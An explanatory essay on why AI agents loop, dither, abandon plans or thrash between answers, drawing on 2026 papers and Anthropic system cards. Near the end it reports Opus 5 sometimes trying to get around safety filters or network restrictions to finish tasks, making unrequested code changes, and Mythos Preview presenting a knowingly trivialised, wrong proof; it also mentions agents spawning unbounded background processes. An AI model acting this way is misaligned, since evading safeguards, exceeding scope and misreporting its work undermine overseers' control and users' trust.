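Here $V_{\text{now}}$ is the expected return of the best choice the agent can make now, $\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{later}}]$ is the expected return of the choice it will make after waiting, and $c$ is any penalty for the extra step. If nothing the agent could observe or work out would change its choice, the two values are equal and waiting only wastes time.

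Suppose the agent in the T-shaped maze doesn't know which arm holds the reward, and choosing the wrong arm ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and no step penalty, pausing for one step increases the expected discounted return if it raises the chance of a correct choice by more than about 5% of its current value, for example from 50% to above 52.6%. If the agent can walk back from the wrong end, a mistake adds only 12 steps, and the pause has to raise the chance from 50% to about 59%. Pausing is therefore most useful just before a move that the agent can't undo, such as a push in Sokoban.

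The Sokoban rewards give a rough estimate of when pacing is worthwhile. The agent gets 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per step. Without discounting, solving a level in 30 steps earns 11, and reaching the 120-step limit with three boxes in place earns −9. Six steps of pacing lower the reward by 0.6, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of solving the level by more than three percentage points. The 4.7% gain from six thinking steps exceeds this threshold if it means percentage points. On an easy level that the agent would solve anyway, the six steps would only lower its reward.

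An agent rarely knows how much further deliberation will improve its choice, so designers use substitute signals to decide whether it should continue. The navigation agent in *C²Nav* (2026) looks back along its route only if its evidence of having arrived is still ambiguous, and it has a limited budget for doing so. This check matters because stopping ends the episode. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Action Head for Tiny Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy refines its next action in rounds and stops when the action has barely changed for several rounds or when it reaches a fixed maximum number of rounds.

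A fixed maximum prevents endless deliberation, but neither it nor a rule that stops when the answer stops changing guarantees that the delay was useful. In *D-World* (2026), some slow episodes consisted of repeated views and small steps that avoided touching an object, even though touching it would have settled the uncertainty. The second rule can stop the agent too early, because an answer can be stable and wrong. The DQN agent in the clothing game would have met that rule on every picture it misread.

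## Why do language-model agents repeat steps and change plans?

A language-model agent needs a program, called the *harness*, to carry out the commands that the model writes. The harness gives the model the goal, the history of the run so far and a list of *tools*, such as a search function or a command line. The model writes a *tool call*, such as a search for a particular phrase, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the history. This cycle, the *agent loop*, repeats with the longer history until the model marks the task as finished or the harness stops it. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) found the loop in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects.

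Unlike the maze-solving mouse, a language-model agent has a memory: the model reads its own past actions at every step, so it should be able to notice that it has already tried something. Agents still get stuck in loops, for four reasons. The model may keep choosing the same action in the same situation, even though it can see that the action failed. It may have lost or misread the record of what it has done. It may drop a plan before finding out whether it works. Or the harness may have no effective rule for stopping.

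### The same action in the same state

The clearest looping comes from models that choose quickly, without reasoning in words. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model that scores each allowed action and picks one. They ran it in three text games, with up to 100 actions per task. In ALFWorld, the agent does household jobs, such as cooling a tomato and putting it in the microwave. In MapReader, it finds its way between locations and fetches an object. In a cooking game, it prepares ingredients and can permanently ruin them. At every step, Jev received the goal, the latest observation, the allowed actions, the full history and a table of confirmed facts.

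Yu and colleagues counted a step as a repeat if Jev had already taken the same action at least twice in the same observed state. The observed state includes things like the agent's location and what it is carrying, but not the history, which grows at every step and so is never the same twice. Of the 100 MapReader tasks, Jev solved all 36 in which it never repeated a step, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did.

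Running time explains part of this contrast. Every failed MapReader task ran for all 100 actions, and an agent can only avoid repeats for that long if it finds at least 50 different combinations of state and action. Any agent that fails in a small world will therefore tend to repeat itself. The amount of repetition is better evidence than whether any occurred. In the failed tasks, 5,360 of 6,100 steps were repeats, which leaves only about 12 other steps per task. Looping tasks averaged fewer than four different repeated combinations. Jev typically entered a short cycle early and stayed in it.

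In one ALFWorld task, Jev put the tomato in the microwave without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave until it reached the limit. To finish the task, it had to take the tomato out again, which would have undone the step that looks most like success.

Yu and colleagues first tried to break the cycles without help from a stronger model. One rule replaced a repeated action with Jev's next-best choice, and the other removed the repeated action from the list and queried Jev again. On MapReader, both rules cut repeats from 5,462 to about 40 and raised success from 39% to 62%.

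Taking the next-best action solved only 23 more tasks, and the other 38 failed although Jev hardly repeated itself. If Jev's main problem had been a value tie between two good routes, this change should have solved most of the tasks. The result suggests that Jev lacked a plan for reaching the goal, which is a form of control failure. But the test doesn't rule out ties completely, because an agent switching between two routes could still use up its 100 actions if it switched in a new place each time.

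In the cooking game, the ban raised the number of games won from 54 to 66, but it also raised the number lost through an irreversible mistake from 3 to 13.

When Jev is about to take the same action in the same state for a third time, Yu and colleagues' method, LoopRoute, hands control to a language model that writes out its reasoning. The language model takes two actions and then hands control back. In the tomato example, it opened the microwave and took the tomato out, and Jev completed the task six steps later. They tried seven language models, and success on MapReader rose to between 97% and 100%.

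The help worked better when a loop triggered it. Yu and colleagues let one of the language models, GLM-5.3, step in at random moments. GLM-5.3 took about as many actions per task as it did under LoopRoute (4.6 compared with 4.5), but the success rate was 74%, compared with 99% under LoopRoute. The random helper took one action at a time, while LoopRoute's helper took up to two in a row, so the difference in success could come from the timing of the help, its length, or both.

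GLM-5.3 also helped more than it might seem, making about a fifth of the moves in tasks that averaged 22 actions. Laya, a weaker fast model, solved no MapReader tasks alone and 88% with help. But the runs with help took 1,763 calls to the language model, compared with 1,740 when the language model played every move itself. So success with help doesn't show that the fast model was close to planning the tasks on its own.

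When the language models controlled every step, they solved 98% to 100% of MapReader tasks, in 12 to 16 steps on average. Yu and colleagues do not report how often these runs looped, but runs this short could not have looped much. Two of the seven models had their separate reasoning mode switched off, though their instructions still required them to write a thought before each action.

Writing out thoughts doesn't always prevent loops. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of samples and another in 28.9%. The second model also repeated its thoughts, and in one run it kept saying it was giving up without doing so. The evaluators concluded that the agent thinks the same thought and therefore takes the same action. The repeated thoughts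 and actions could also have a common cause. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that models that generate text piece by piece can fall into self-reinforcing loops. An agent's history is text, so each repeated call may give the model one more example to copy.

Some loops seem easy to break. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), success was lower where more trials contained loops (a correlation of −0.69), and the results suggest that moderate noise in the model's observations made loops less likely. If a small disturbance can end a loop, the model probably preferred the looping action only weakly. In *TIDE* (2026), larger models looped less than smaller ones from the same family. The small model Qwen3-4B had a loop ratio of 32.0% on FrozenLake, a simple grid game. However, some agents with few loops still did badly.

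### Lost or misread progress

An agent can avoid repeating a step only if it has a record of having taken it. In ALFWorld, Jev solved 104 of 134 tasks with its full input, but only 14 when its input contained just the goal and the current observation.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the harness replaces older parts of the agent's history with a summary. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects looping. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves with tools. They counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and got exactly the same result.

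With the full history, 29.0% of runs contained a loop. The share rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got the one at row 3, column 0. Later it ran the same search twice more and got the same server each time, because it had not marked that server as visited.

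Chen and colleagues tested whether forgetting causes repeats by taking 300 points just after a summary and preparing two versions of each history, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result and one without them. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included this record and in 48.8% when it didn't. The versions were otherwise identical, so the missing record must cause most of the difference.

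The model can also use the record to distinguish pointless repeats from sensible ones. Where the agent had looped, the record lowered the share of repeats from 53.3% to 16.5%. Where an earlier call had returned a different result, so trying again was reasonable, it lowered the share only from 64.8% to 51.7%.

Forgetting explains about half of the looping that occurs when the harness summarises an agent's history. In 32.1% of runs, the agent repeated only calls that had been summarised. In another 25.2%, it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, which is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped when the agent had its full history. Agents given summaries with an explicit list or trace of past actions did little better than those given ordinary summaries, looping in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs.

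Chen and colleagues took 250 points where an agent had looped, repeating a call it could see it had already made, and compared the looping call with the call that later broke the loop. The untrained model gave the loop-breaking call the higher probability at 49.6% of the points. That resembles a value tie, but the figure measures only which call ranked higher, not by how much. A model that strongly preferred the looping call at half of the points and the loop-breaking call at the other half would get the same score.

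The loops rarely look like hesitation between two options. The agent alternated between two versions of the same call (A, then B, then A) in only about 3% of tasks, with or without summaries. This count only covers alternation within three calls, so it would miss an agent that switches between two plans over dozens of steps.

Blocking repeated calls helped Qwen3-8B even less than it helped Jev. Chen and colleagues had the harness reject these calls and return the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and success stayed at about 25%. This may be because Jev chooses from a list, so a ban forces it to do something else, while Qwen3-8B can propose the same call again on its next turn.

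The paper's method, DeLoop, trains the model instead. It searches the agent's own runs for a looping call and the first later call that broke the loop, then trains the model to prefer the loop-breaking call in the situation where it looped. This cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15.00 to 4.67. The success rate hardly changed, at 25.9% compared with 25.1%. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, each gained about 7 percentage points in success rate, recovering most of what they had lost because of the summaries.

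The trained model loops less partly because it stops sooner. At the 250 looping points, it chose the recorded loop-breaking call about as often as the untrained model (19.2% compared with 20.8%), but it declared the task finished 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit that explains why this matters. Suppose that, after a summary, each action the agent takes has a probability of at least $\delta$ of being a repeat, given what the agent can see. If the agent makes at most $\varepsilon$ repeats per task on average, then it can take at most

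$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

such actions per task on average. With $\delta = 0.25$ and one repeat per task, that is four actions. An agent that cannot tell old actions from new ones can therefore loop less only by doing less.

The trained agent also loops less than the untrained agent in runs of similar length. Among runs of 6 to 10 steps, the share with loops fell from 33.2% to 13.1%. On 164 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average, and it solved 30.1% of those runs in 2.7 steps. The untrained agent took 13.0 steps to solve the same share, so its extra steps were not useful delay, unlike the Sokoban network's pacing.

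Runs with loops fail more often. Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of runs with a loop and 68% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the rates were 48% and 12%. But hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures.

### Plans that agents do not follow

An agent can also fail by moving on too soon. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes a *step loop*, in which the agent repeats an action or intention without progress, from an *action mismatch*, in which an action contradicts the thought just before it. An agent that changes plans may show neither fault, because its thoughts can drift away from the plan while each action still matches the latest thought. Wei points out that a model can revise its plan halfway through and overwrite the old version in its history, so nobody can later tell which plan led to which action. His paper proposes a design and reports no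 experiments.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents keep to their plans. Three models each wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in view. A program compared the plan with the agent's actions and counted it as kept only if the agent carried out every step it could check, in the planned order. The agent could take other actions in between.

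In their summary, Oota and colleagues report that agents kept 22% to 45% of their plans on ALFWorld and on two other benchmarks, one for web browsing and one for software repair. However, the lowest rate in their table is 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on software repair. Rates were higher on WebArena, a second web benchmark, but the reported range is 42% to 68% in the table and 66% to 69% in the text.

Longer plans survived less often, partly because they have more steps that can change. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 36.7% of plans with four or five steps, which implies about an 80% chance of keeping each step. At that rate, it would keep about 23% of plans with six or seven steps, close to the 21.4% it actually kept. Survival rates for the other two models fell much further than a constant chance per step would explain. Gemma's dropped from 49.6% to 4.8%.

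These figures cover more than abandoned plans, because an agent would also fail the check if it skipped a step that turned out to be unnecessary. The checking program is also imprecise. Oota and colleagues compared it with two people on 100 ALFWorld runs, using a score where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two people, who scored only 0.35 against each other, so it is apparently hard even for people to judge whether an agent kept to its plan.

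Making the agent stick to its plan is a better test of whether departing from the plan does harm. Oota and colleagues built versions of the agent in which the software, rather than the model, decides which part of the plan comes next. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that each model solved.

| How the agent uses a plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
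| It has no plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
| It sees its plan but can depart from it | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
| The software holds it to a fixed plan | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| The software follows the plan and lets the agent revise the rest after each step | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 |

Following a fixed plan helped Gemma a great deal, DeepSeek somewhat and Qwen hardly at all. All three did better still when they could revise the remaining steps based on what they had found, so changing a plan is not necessarily a fault. The highest score in these tests, 91.8% for DeepSeek, came from an agent that made several plans, carried out each one and picked the most promising run. But that agent had more attempts than the others, and Oota and colleagues found that retrying a single setup three times did about as well.

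### Dropping a line of thought

A model can also change course within a single answer, before it acts. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied early *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They proposed that these models often drop a promising idea too early, and called this *underthinking*. Underthinking differs from answer thrashing, in which a model switches between two answers.

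Wang and colleagues split each response into "thoughts" wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. On hard contest mathematics, wrong responses were on average 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach. This doesn't show that switching causes mistakes, because harder problems produced more switching and would produce more mistakes anyway.

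They therefore asked two other models to judge whether each thought could have led to the right answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one such thought. In one response of 7,681 tokens, the first of 25 thoughts was already on the right track, and it ended at token 411. Wang and colleagues scored the waste as the share of the response that came after the first correct thought:

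$$1 - \frac{411}{7681} \approx 0.95$$

The 70% figure is less reliable than it looks. The judging models could see the correct answer, and they wrongly approved 10 of 55 bad thoughts in a test. If such errors were independent, a response with seven bad thoughts and no good ones would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one approved.

Making models switch less often tests whether premature switching causes their wrong answers. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the model's scores (logits) for tokens such as "alternatively", which cuts the odds of choosing them to about a twentieth. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, this lowered the average number of switching tokens in DeepSeek-R1's responses from 13.8 to 5.7, and its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. A weaker model, QwQ-32B-Preview, gained more, from 38.3% to 44.1%, although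 its switching tokens fell only from 16.1 to 13.9. If premature switching were the main reason for DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, cutting it by more than half should have raised accuracy by more than one percentage point.

Telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea had little effect on its switching, and its accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%.

Much stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Later research has suggested other explanations for looping in reasoning models. *Agents of Chaos* cites one study that attributes it to an aversion to steps that are correct but harder. Another study attributes it to circular reasoning that reinforces itself through *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier text when it produces the next token.

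### Software with no stopping rule

In the experiments, stuck runs ended at a limit of 100 actions for Jev and 30 turns for Qwen3-8B. A stuck agent in everyday use stops only if its harness also has a limit.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *infinite agentic loop* for a cycle in the software that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents, with no effective limit. In one example, from the agent platform bisheng, the code calls the model again for as long as the model's reply requests a tool. When the model requests a web search, the code adds the request to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The code contains a break instruction, but it only ends a smaller loop inside the main one. There is no limit on the number of searches or the time they take, so the run ends only when the model stops requesting tools.

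Hou and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such cycles in source code without running it. It flagged 74 cases in 6,549 agent projects, and they confirmed 68 of these by hand. The confirmed cases came from 47 projects, about 0.7% of the sample. The true share may be higher, because the program can miss cases. The figure also excludes agents that stay busy without making progress if the code alone does not reveal it. The result shows that these projects can run without end, but not how often they do.

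Widely used toolkits for building agents let developers limit the number of turns. Hou and colleagues explain that developers sometimes leave the limit out, set it so that it has no effect, or put it outside the loop it should limit. They also warn that an attacker could exploit a missing limit by sending the agent a document or request that makes it keep retrying.

Agents can get stuck in loops even without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* tested agents with access to email, a chat service and files. The agents got into circular conversations that used up resources, and they responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

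A limit on the number of turns also cuts off long tasks that are going well. The alternative is to look for repetition. Chen and colleagues note that OpenHands, a platform for software agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. The rule has to compare results as well as actions because an agent can repeat an earlier call and get a new result. In the CodeGym runs with the full history, 8.9% of actions did this, while only 6.6% were true loops. A rule that requires identical steps in a row could also miss an agent that cycles through several different actions, as Jev did with the microwave.

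## What do language models do when two answers or aims pull against each other?

A language model can also go back and forth without any tools, in the reasoning it writes before it answers. The clearest example is a geometry problem in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the company reported its tests of that model. Opus 4.6 was looking for the area $S$ of a triangle and had got as far as

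$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives $S = 24$. The model first wrote 48, then checked the sum and got 24. It noticed the mistake but kept repeating it, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident". At one point it blamed a demon and proposed to accept 48 and move on. In its final response, it derived 24 in one line and gave the area as 48 cm² in the next.

Anthropic uses the term *answer thrashing* for a model's oscillation between two candidate answers. In the published excerpt, the model's working always gives 24 after the first line, but it sometimes states the answer as 24 and sometimes as 48, so the oscillation doesn't seem to come from doubt about the calculation.

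### How a wrong answer key can create a habit

When developers train a model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, a program typically compares the model's final answer with a stored answer, the *label*, and rewards a match. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with a wrong label. In the triangle problem, the model had earned more reward for answering 48. According to Anthropic, the model had internalised 48, which then conflicted with the answer it worked out.

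Training on a wrong label can turn a rare mistake into a habit. Suppose a model attempts an algebra problem 100 times, giving the correct answer, 24, in 95 attempts and 48 in the other five. If the problem is mislabelled as 48, and an answer earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.05. A common learning rule makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, so each wrong response gets a push of +0.95 and each correct one a push of −0.05. After enough rounds, 48 becomes the usual answer. No correct working leads to 48, so the network most easily learns a direct link from the problem to the number. Training on correctly labelled problems still rewards sound algebra, so the model ends up with competing influences that favour different answers only on the mislabelled problem.

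A language model writes one token at a time and can't delete what it has written, so it can only add a correction after a slip. Suppose that whenever it states the answer, the habit contributes $h$ to the score for 48 and the calculation contributes $c$ to the score for 24. If these are the only two options, the probability of writing 48 is

$$P(48) = \frac{e^{h}}{e^{h} + e^{c}}$$

With $h - c = 2.2$, the model writes 48 in 90% of attempts. Checking the algebra again helps only if it raises $c$. Each time the model writes 48 by mistake, $h$ may rise, because the text then contains one more 48 to copy.

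Anthropic used an attribution graph, a map of which internal features led to a given output, to trace the answer 48 to a feature that promotes writing "48". This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. For one token of the problem, the oracle described the model as recognising a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

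The timing is good evidence against a simple arithmetic slip, because the network already had 48 before it calculated anything. But the analysis covers one transcript, and the oracle's description would also fit a model that had encountered the wrong answer before reinforcement learning began. A stronger test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model then writes 24, much as Mini and colleagues edited the maze agent's activations. Anthropic's account of the triangle problem does not include such a test.

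### Cases that a wrong label does not explain

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described answer thrashing more broadly, as cases where the model "intends to say a certain word, but outputs a different one", recognises the mistake and repeatedly fails to correct it. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, since wrong labels do not account for cases such as thrashing on variable names in code.

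*Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes two examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had concluded that the answer was 405 or 810 milliwatts. A wrong answer key might have caused this, since 81.0 looks like 810 with a misplaced decimal point, but the notes don't mention one. In the other, the model tried to type the name `UseDefaultIfEmpty` but repeatedly wrote `UseFieldNameByDefault`. A wrong answer key is an unlikely cause here, because a wrong name usually breaks a program and would not normally earn a reward.

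Anthropic now suggests that the model memorises sequences in general, not just answers. This fits all the reported examples, but it is harder to test because almost any wrong word could be called memorised. A test would need to show that the wrong word appeared in the training data more often than the intended word, or in a very similar context.

The model may also have conflicting aims, trying both to be right and to earn the reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, and in the triangle problem, 48 was the rewarded answer. But the model mentions no grader in the published excerpt and mostly treats 48 as a slip. A conflict between aims also can't explain the variable name.

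In all three examples the model keeps producing the same wrong word, so a specific habit fits best as an explanation. If the fault lay in the model's general control over its output, the wrong word would probably vary between attempts. However, there are few published examples, and Anthropic chose them.

On this reading, thrashing over a word is closer to a control failure than to indecision, because the model has settled on an answer but competing influences keep it from writing that answer reliably.

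### When the model is really undecided

Later cards describe a different pattern, in which the model changes its mind about which answer is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a probability problem for which the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It reasoned that the reading behind 2/5 used more of the information in the problem and that the reading behind 1/3 made the problem better defined. It gave 1/3 as its final answer, reconsidered from scratch, and put the odds at 50-50 or perhaps 55-45. It changed its mind 30 times before committing to an answer.

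This is a value tie. If the grader accepts only one answer and the odds really are 55-45, picking the favourite succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Further thought is unlikely to gain much because the wording of the problem does not change. If each reconsideration is equally likely to favour either answer, 30 changes take about 60 reconsiderations on average. A switching margin of, say, 20 percentage points would have ended the episode early.

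In one training example, Opus 4.8 was deciding which host names a program should accept, apparently as names for the local computer. It considered `localhost` and `.localhost`, with or without `.local`. In the excerpt, it declared a choice final four times and ended with the one it had declared final first. Most of the wavering was therefore wasted, unlike the Sokoban network's pacing, which improved its plan. The considerations included matching the Firefox browser and passing the tests, so the model may have faced some conflict between aims as well as a tie.

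| Example | Does the model change its mind about the right answer? | Cause that Anthropic suggests | How the episode ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle area (Opus 4.6) | Hardly | Reward for a wrong answer | The model answered 48 |
| Power in milliwatts (Mythos Preview) | Not in favour of 81.0 | A memorised sequence | Not reported |
| Variable name (Mythos Preview) | No | A memorised sequence | Not reported |
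| Probability, 1/3 or 2/5 (Opus 5) | Yes, 30 times | Two defensible answers | The model committed to one |
| Host names (Opus 4.8) | Yes, repeatedly | None given | The model returned to its first choice |

### How often it happens and how it ends

Anthropic estimates that thrashing over a word occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was around 70% less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was roughly 0.03%.

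Changing one's mind is far more common. For Opus 5, Anthropic counted episodes of "sustained uncertainty", in which the model commits to an answer and then reverses itself at least ten times. The share of such episodes never exceeded 4% during the later stage of training, whereas for Opus 4.8 it exceeded 10% early in that stage. The two kinds of figure come from different methods, so only the large difference between them is informative.

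The drop in thrashing from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview can't be extended to later models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic graded 2,000 transcripts at regular intervals, which would probably have missed thrashing. If it occurred in 0.01% of transcripts, a sample of that size would contain a case only about one time in five. In Opus 5's training, Anthropic tracked general frustration or anxiety and frustrated outbursts, but not thrashing.

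In most of the Mythos Preview episodes, the model recovered and gave the user the right output. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. If the model wrote the wrong word with a fixed probability of 90%, its final answer would also be wrong 90% of the time, however many corrections came before. Since most final answers are right, the model's tendency to write the wrong word must usually weaken before then, perhaps because the surrounding text has changed or the model has found another way to write the word.

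All the published examples of thrashing come from training. Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind when people used Opus 4.6 in an ordinary pilot, and it expected little outside training. That expectation is reasonable when a wrong label causes the thrashing, because few users will ask the exact question that was mislabelled. It is less well supported when the cause is a memorised sequence, since programmers use models to write variable names all the time.

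Rare cases would also be hard to find in ordinary use. Anthropic studied the emotional tone of Opus 4.8's conversations by running an automated tool over 40,000 from its chat service and 40,000 from its coding tool. At the rate seen in training, each set would contain about four cases of thrashing. The automated tool doesn't report groups of conversations below a minimum size, so it probably wouldn't have shown these cases.

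### Apparent distress

The text of these thrashing episodes often reads like distress, with capitals, groans and swearing. Anthropic looked for matching features inside Opus 4.6 using a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a network's activations into simpler patterns. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress. It was active in about 0.5% of training episodes overall, around 15 times the estimated rate of thrashing, so it is a poor detector of thrashing. A feature for apologising over slips such as mistyping was active in many of the thrashing transcripts. A frustration feature was active in some of them, and also when the model was stuck on an integral that kept reducing to $I = I$.

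Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations linked to various emotion words over 40 thrashing episodes. The activations for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. This timing suggests that the emotional pattern is a response to the wrong answer, though it could also help to keep the episode going.

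In an interview with Anthropic, one instance of Opus 4.6 said thrashing might be a genuinely bad experience, because the model knows what is right and cannot act on it. Anthropic considers such interviews an imperfect method. It had also shown some of the instances drafts of the system card, so the reply may partly reflect Anthropic's own description.

Anthropic does not claim that its models suffer, and is uncertain whether welfare applies to them at all. In the Opus 4.8 card, it adds that inferring welfare from emotional text assumes that the text accurately reflects the states of whatever might have them, and that those states matter roughly as they would in a human. It calls both assumptions highly uncertain.

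Both wavering and outbursts declined by the end of Opus 4.8's training. Anthropic thinks the model really became less uncertain and frustrated, since no intervention penalised it for expressing uncertainty or frustration. But other rewards could have discouraged wavering indirectly, for example if long, undecided responses scored worse.

### Two aims in one task

An agent can often serve two competing aims, but it can't usefully compromise between answers of 24 and 48 by answering 36. Suppose an agent has to keep two stocks from running out. Each starts at 10 units and loses 2 per turn, and the agent can add 4 units to one stock per turn. If it alternates between them, both stay near 10 indefinitely. If it always refills the same stock, the other is empty after five turns. Counting reversals would make the alternating agent look indecisive, and the total stock is 20 either way, so the level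 of the lower stock is a better measure.

The cards offer some looser evidence of what models do when aims conflict, though none of it comes from a task like this. Eleos AI Research, an outside group whose findings appear in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, tested the model on tasks it had said it was reluctant to do, such as writing in upbeat corporate language. The model did these tasks without protest when instructed to, but declined many of them when told that the user did not care whether they got done. Eleos's summary does not mention the model wavering between doing a task and declining it.

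Opus 5 showed something similar in a programming test that penalises changes beyond the request. At its highest effort settings, it scored worse because it also made improvements that nobody had asked for. These were sometimes helpful, so the model was pursuing two aims, doing the requested job and improving the code. A short instruction to stay within the task recovered the score on most of the affected problems, which shows that a clear priority in the prompt can settle a conflict of this kind. Anthropic concludes that the model was already able to keep to the task.

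Sometimes a model drops one aim to pursue the other. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored inside the company, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, so that it could finish the user's task.

In one training episode, Mythos Preview wavered between giving up and continuing when it had to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. It soon noticed that the statement was underspecified but kept trying, even while writing that it was giving up. It then stopped trying to prove what the problem asked but still aimed to deliver a proof. It set the free variables to zero, which made the inequality trivial, reworked this version 56 times, and confidently presented a wrong proof. Anthropic found that activations for "desperate" rose during the failed attempts, fell when the model settled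 on the trivial version, and rose again when it briefly doubted that this would work.

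## Which tests tell the explanations apart?

Any of the four explanations could account for an agent that walks three steps into one arm of the T-shaped maze, turns round and does the same in the other arm. Watching the agent for longer rarely shows which one is right, because different causes can produce the same path. An observer learns more by making a change that should affect the agent's behaviour differently depending on the explanation.

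The table lists changes of this kind. "Tested" means the cell's entry comes from an experiment. "Partly tested" means the experiment also changed other things, or its agents were not undecided to begin with. All other cells are predictions.

| Change | Competing influences | Value tie | Control failure | Useful delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one target | Agent goes to the other | Agent goes to the other if its errors are small | Agent still fails | Waiting stops if it served the choice |
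| Add a small bonus to one target | Often no change | Agent takes that target | No change | Agent still waits, then chooses |
| Add randomness | Agent drifts off and may return | Agent escapes a two-square trap | Tested: agent repeats a mistake less often | Agent does worse |
| Remove randomness | Agent may freeze or commit | Partly tested: agent changes sides less often | Agent repeats one mistake | No change |
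| Supply memory of past steps | No change unless the memory holds its choice | Tested: agent settles if the memory holds its choice | Tested: agent repeats fewer steps | No change |
| Forbid the repeated action | Agent stalls in another way | Agent usually arrives | Tested: repeats drop, many tasks still fail | Agent does worse |
| Allow more computation | No change | No change | Partly tested: agent improves if it lacked a plan | Tested: most pacing stops |
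| Edit the representation of one target | Partly tested: agent goes to the other | A slight edit tips the choice | Agent still fails | Agent still waits, then chooses |

The tested results in the table come from very different agents. Randomness helped Ghosh and colleagues' clothing classifier, one remembered bit helped de Priester and colleagues' vehicle, and extra thinking time helped Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network. No row has tested results for all four explanations, so a result from one agent has to be compared with predictions for the other explanations.

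Removing one target is usually the easiest change. It also checks whether the agent is undecided at all, since indecision requires a target the agent can reach. The observer should remove each target in turn. If the agent reaches whichever one is left, it has the skills it needs, so control failure is unlikely.

This test can mislead when a value tie comes with large estimation errors. In the corridor with a target ten steps away on each side and $\gamma = 0.99$, a step towards a lone target is worth about 0.018 more than a step away from it, which is no larger than the right move's advantage when both targets are present. If each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.02, a greedy agent that starts in the middle reaches an end about 8% of the time with two targets, and reaches the remaining target about 6% of the time with one. An observer would attribute this to control failure,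 which is partly right because the agent can't reliably tell good moves from bad ones even with only one target.

Banning repeated actions does little to separate the causes, because it removes the visible symptom whatever the cause. The test should measure whether the agent then reaches a target.

If an agent can reach each target when the other is absent, but still oscillates between them when both are present, even after it has had time to compute and any information it could be waiting for, the cause is probably competing influences or a tie in value. Adding a small bonus to one target may distinguish these two causes.

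### Adding a small bonus

Philosophers devised this test for people. In an example from Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equal, a slightly better legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Chang (2002) uses this Small-Improvement Argument in *The possibility of parity* against the view that two comparable things must be equal unless one is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a similar argument about preferences goes back to the 1950s.

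The argument has three premises: A is neither better nor worse than B, A+ is better than A, and A+ is not better than B. A and B can't be equal, because if they were, A+ would also be better than B.

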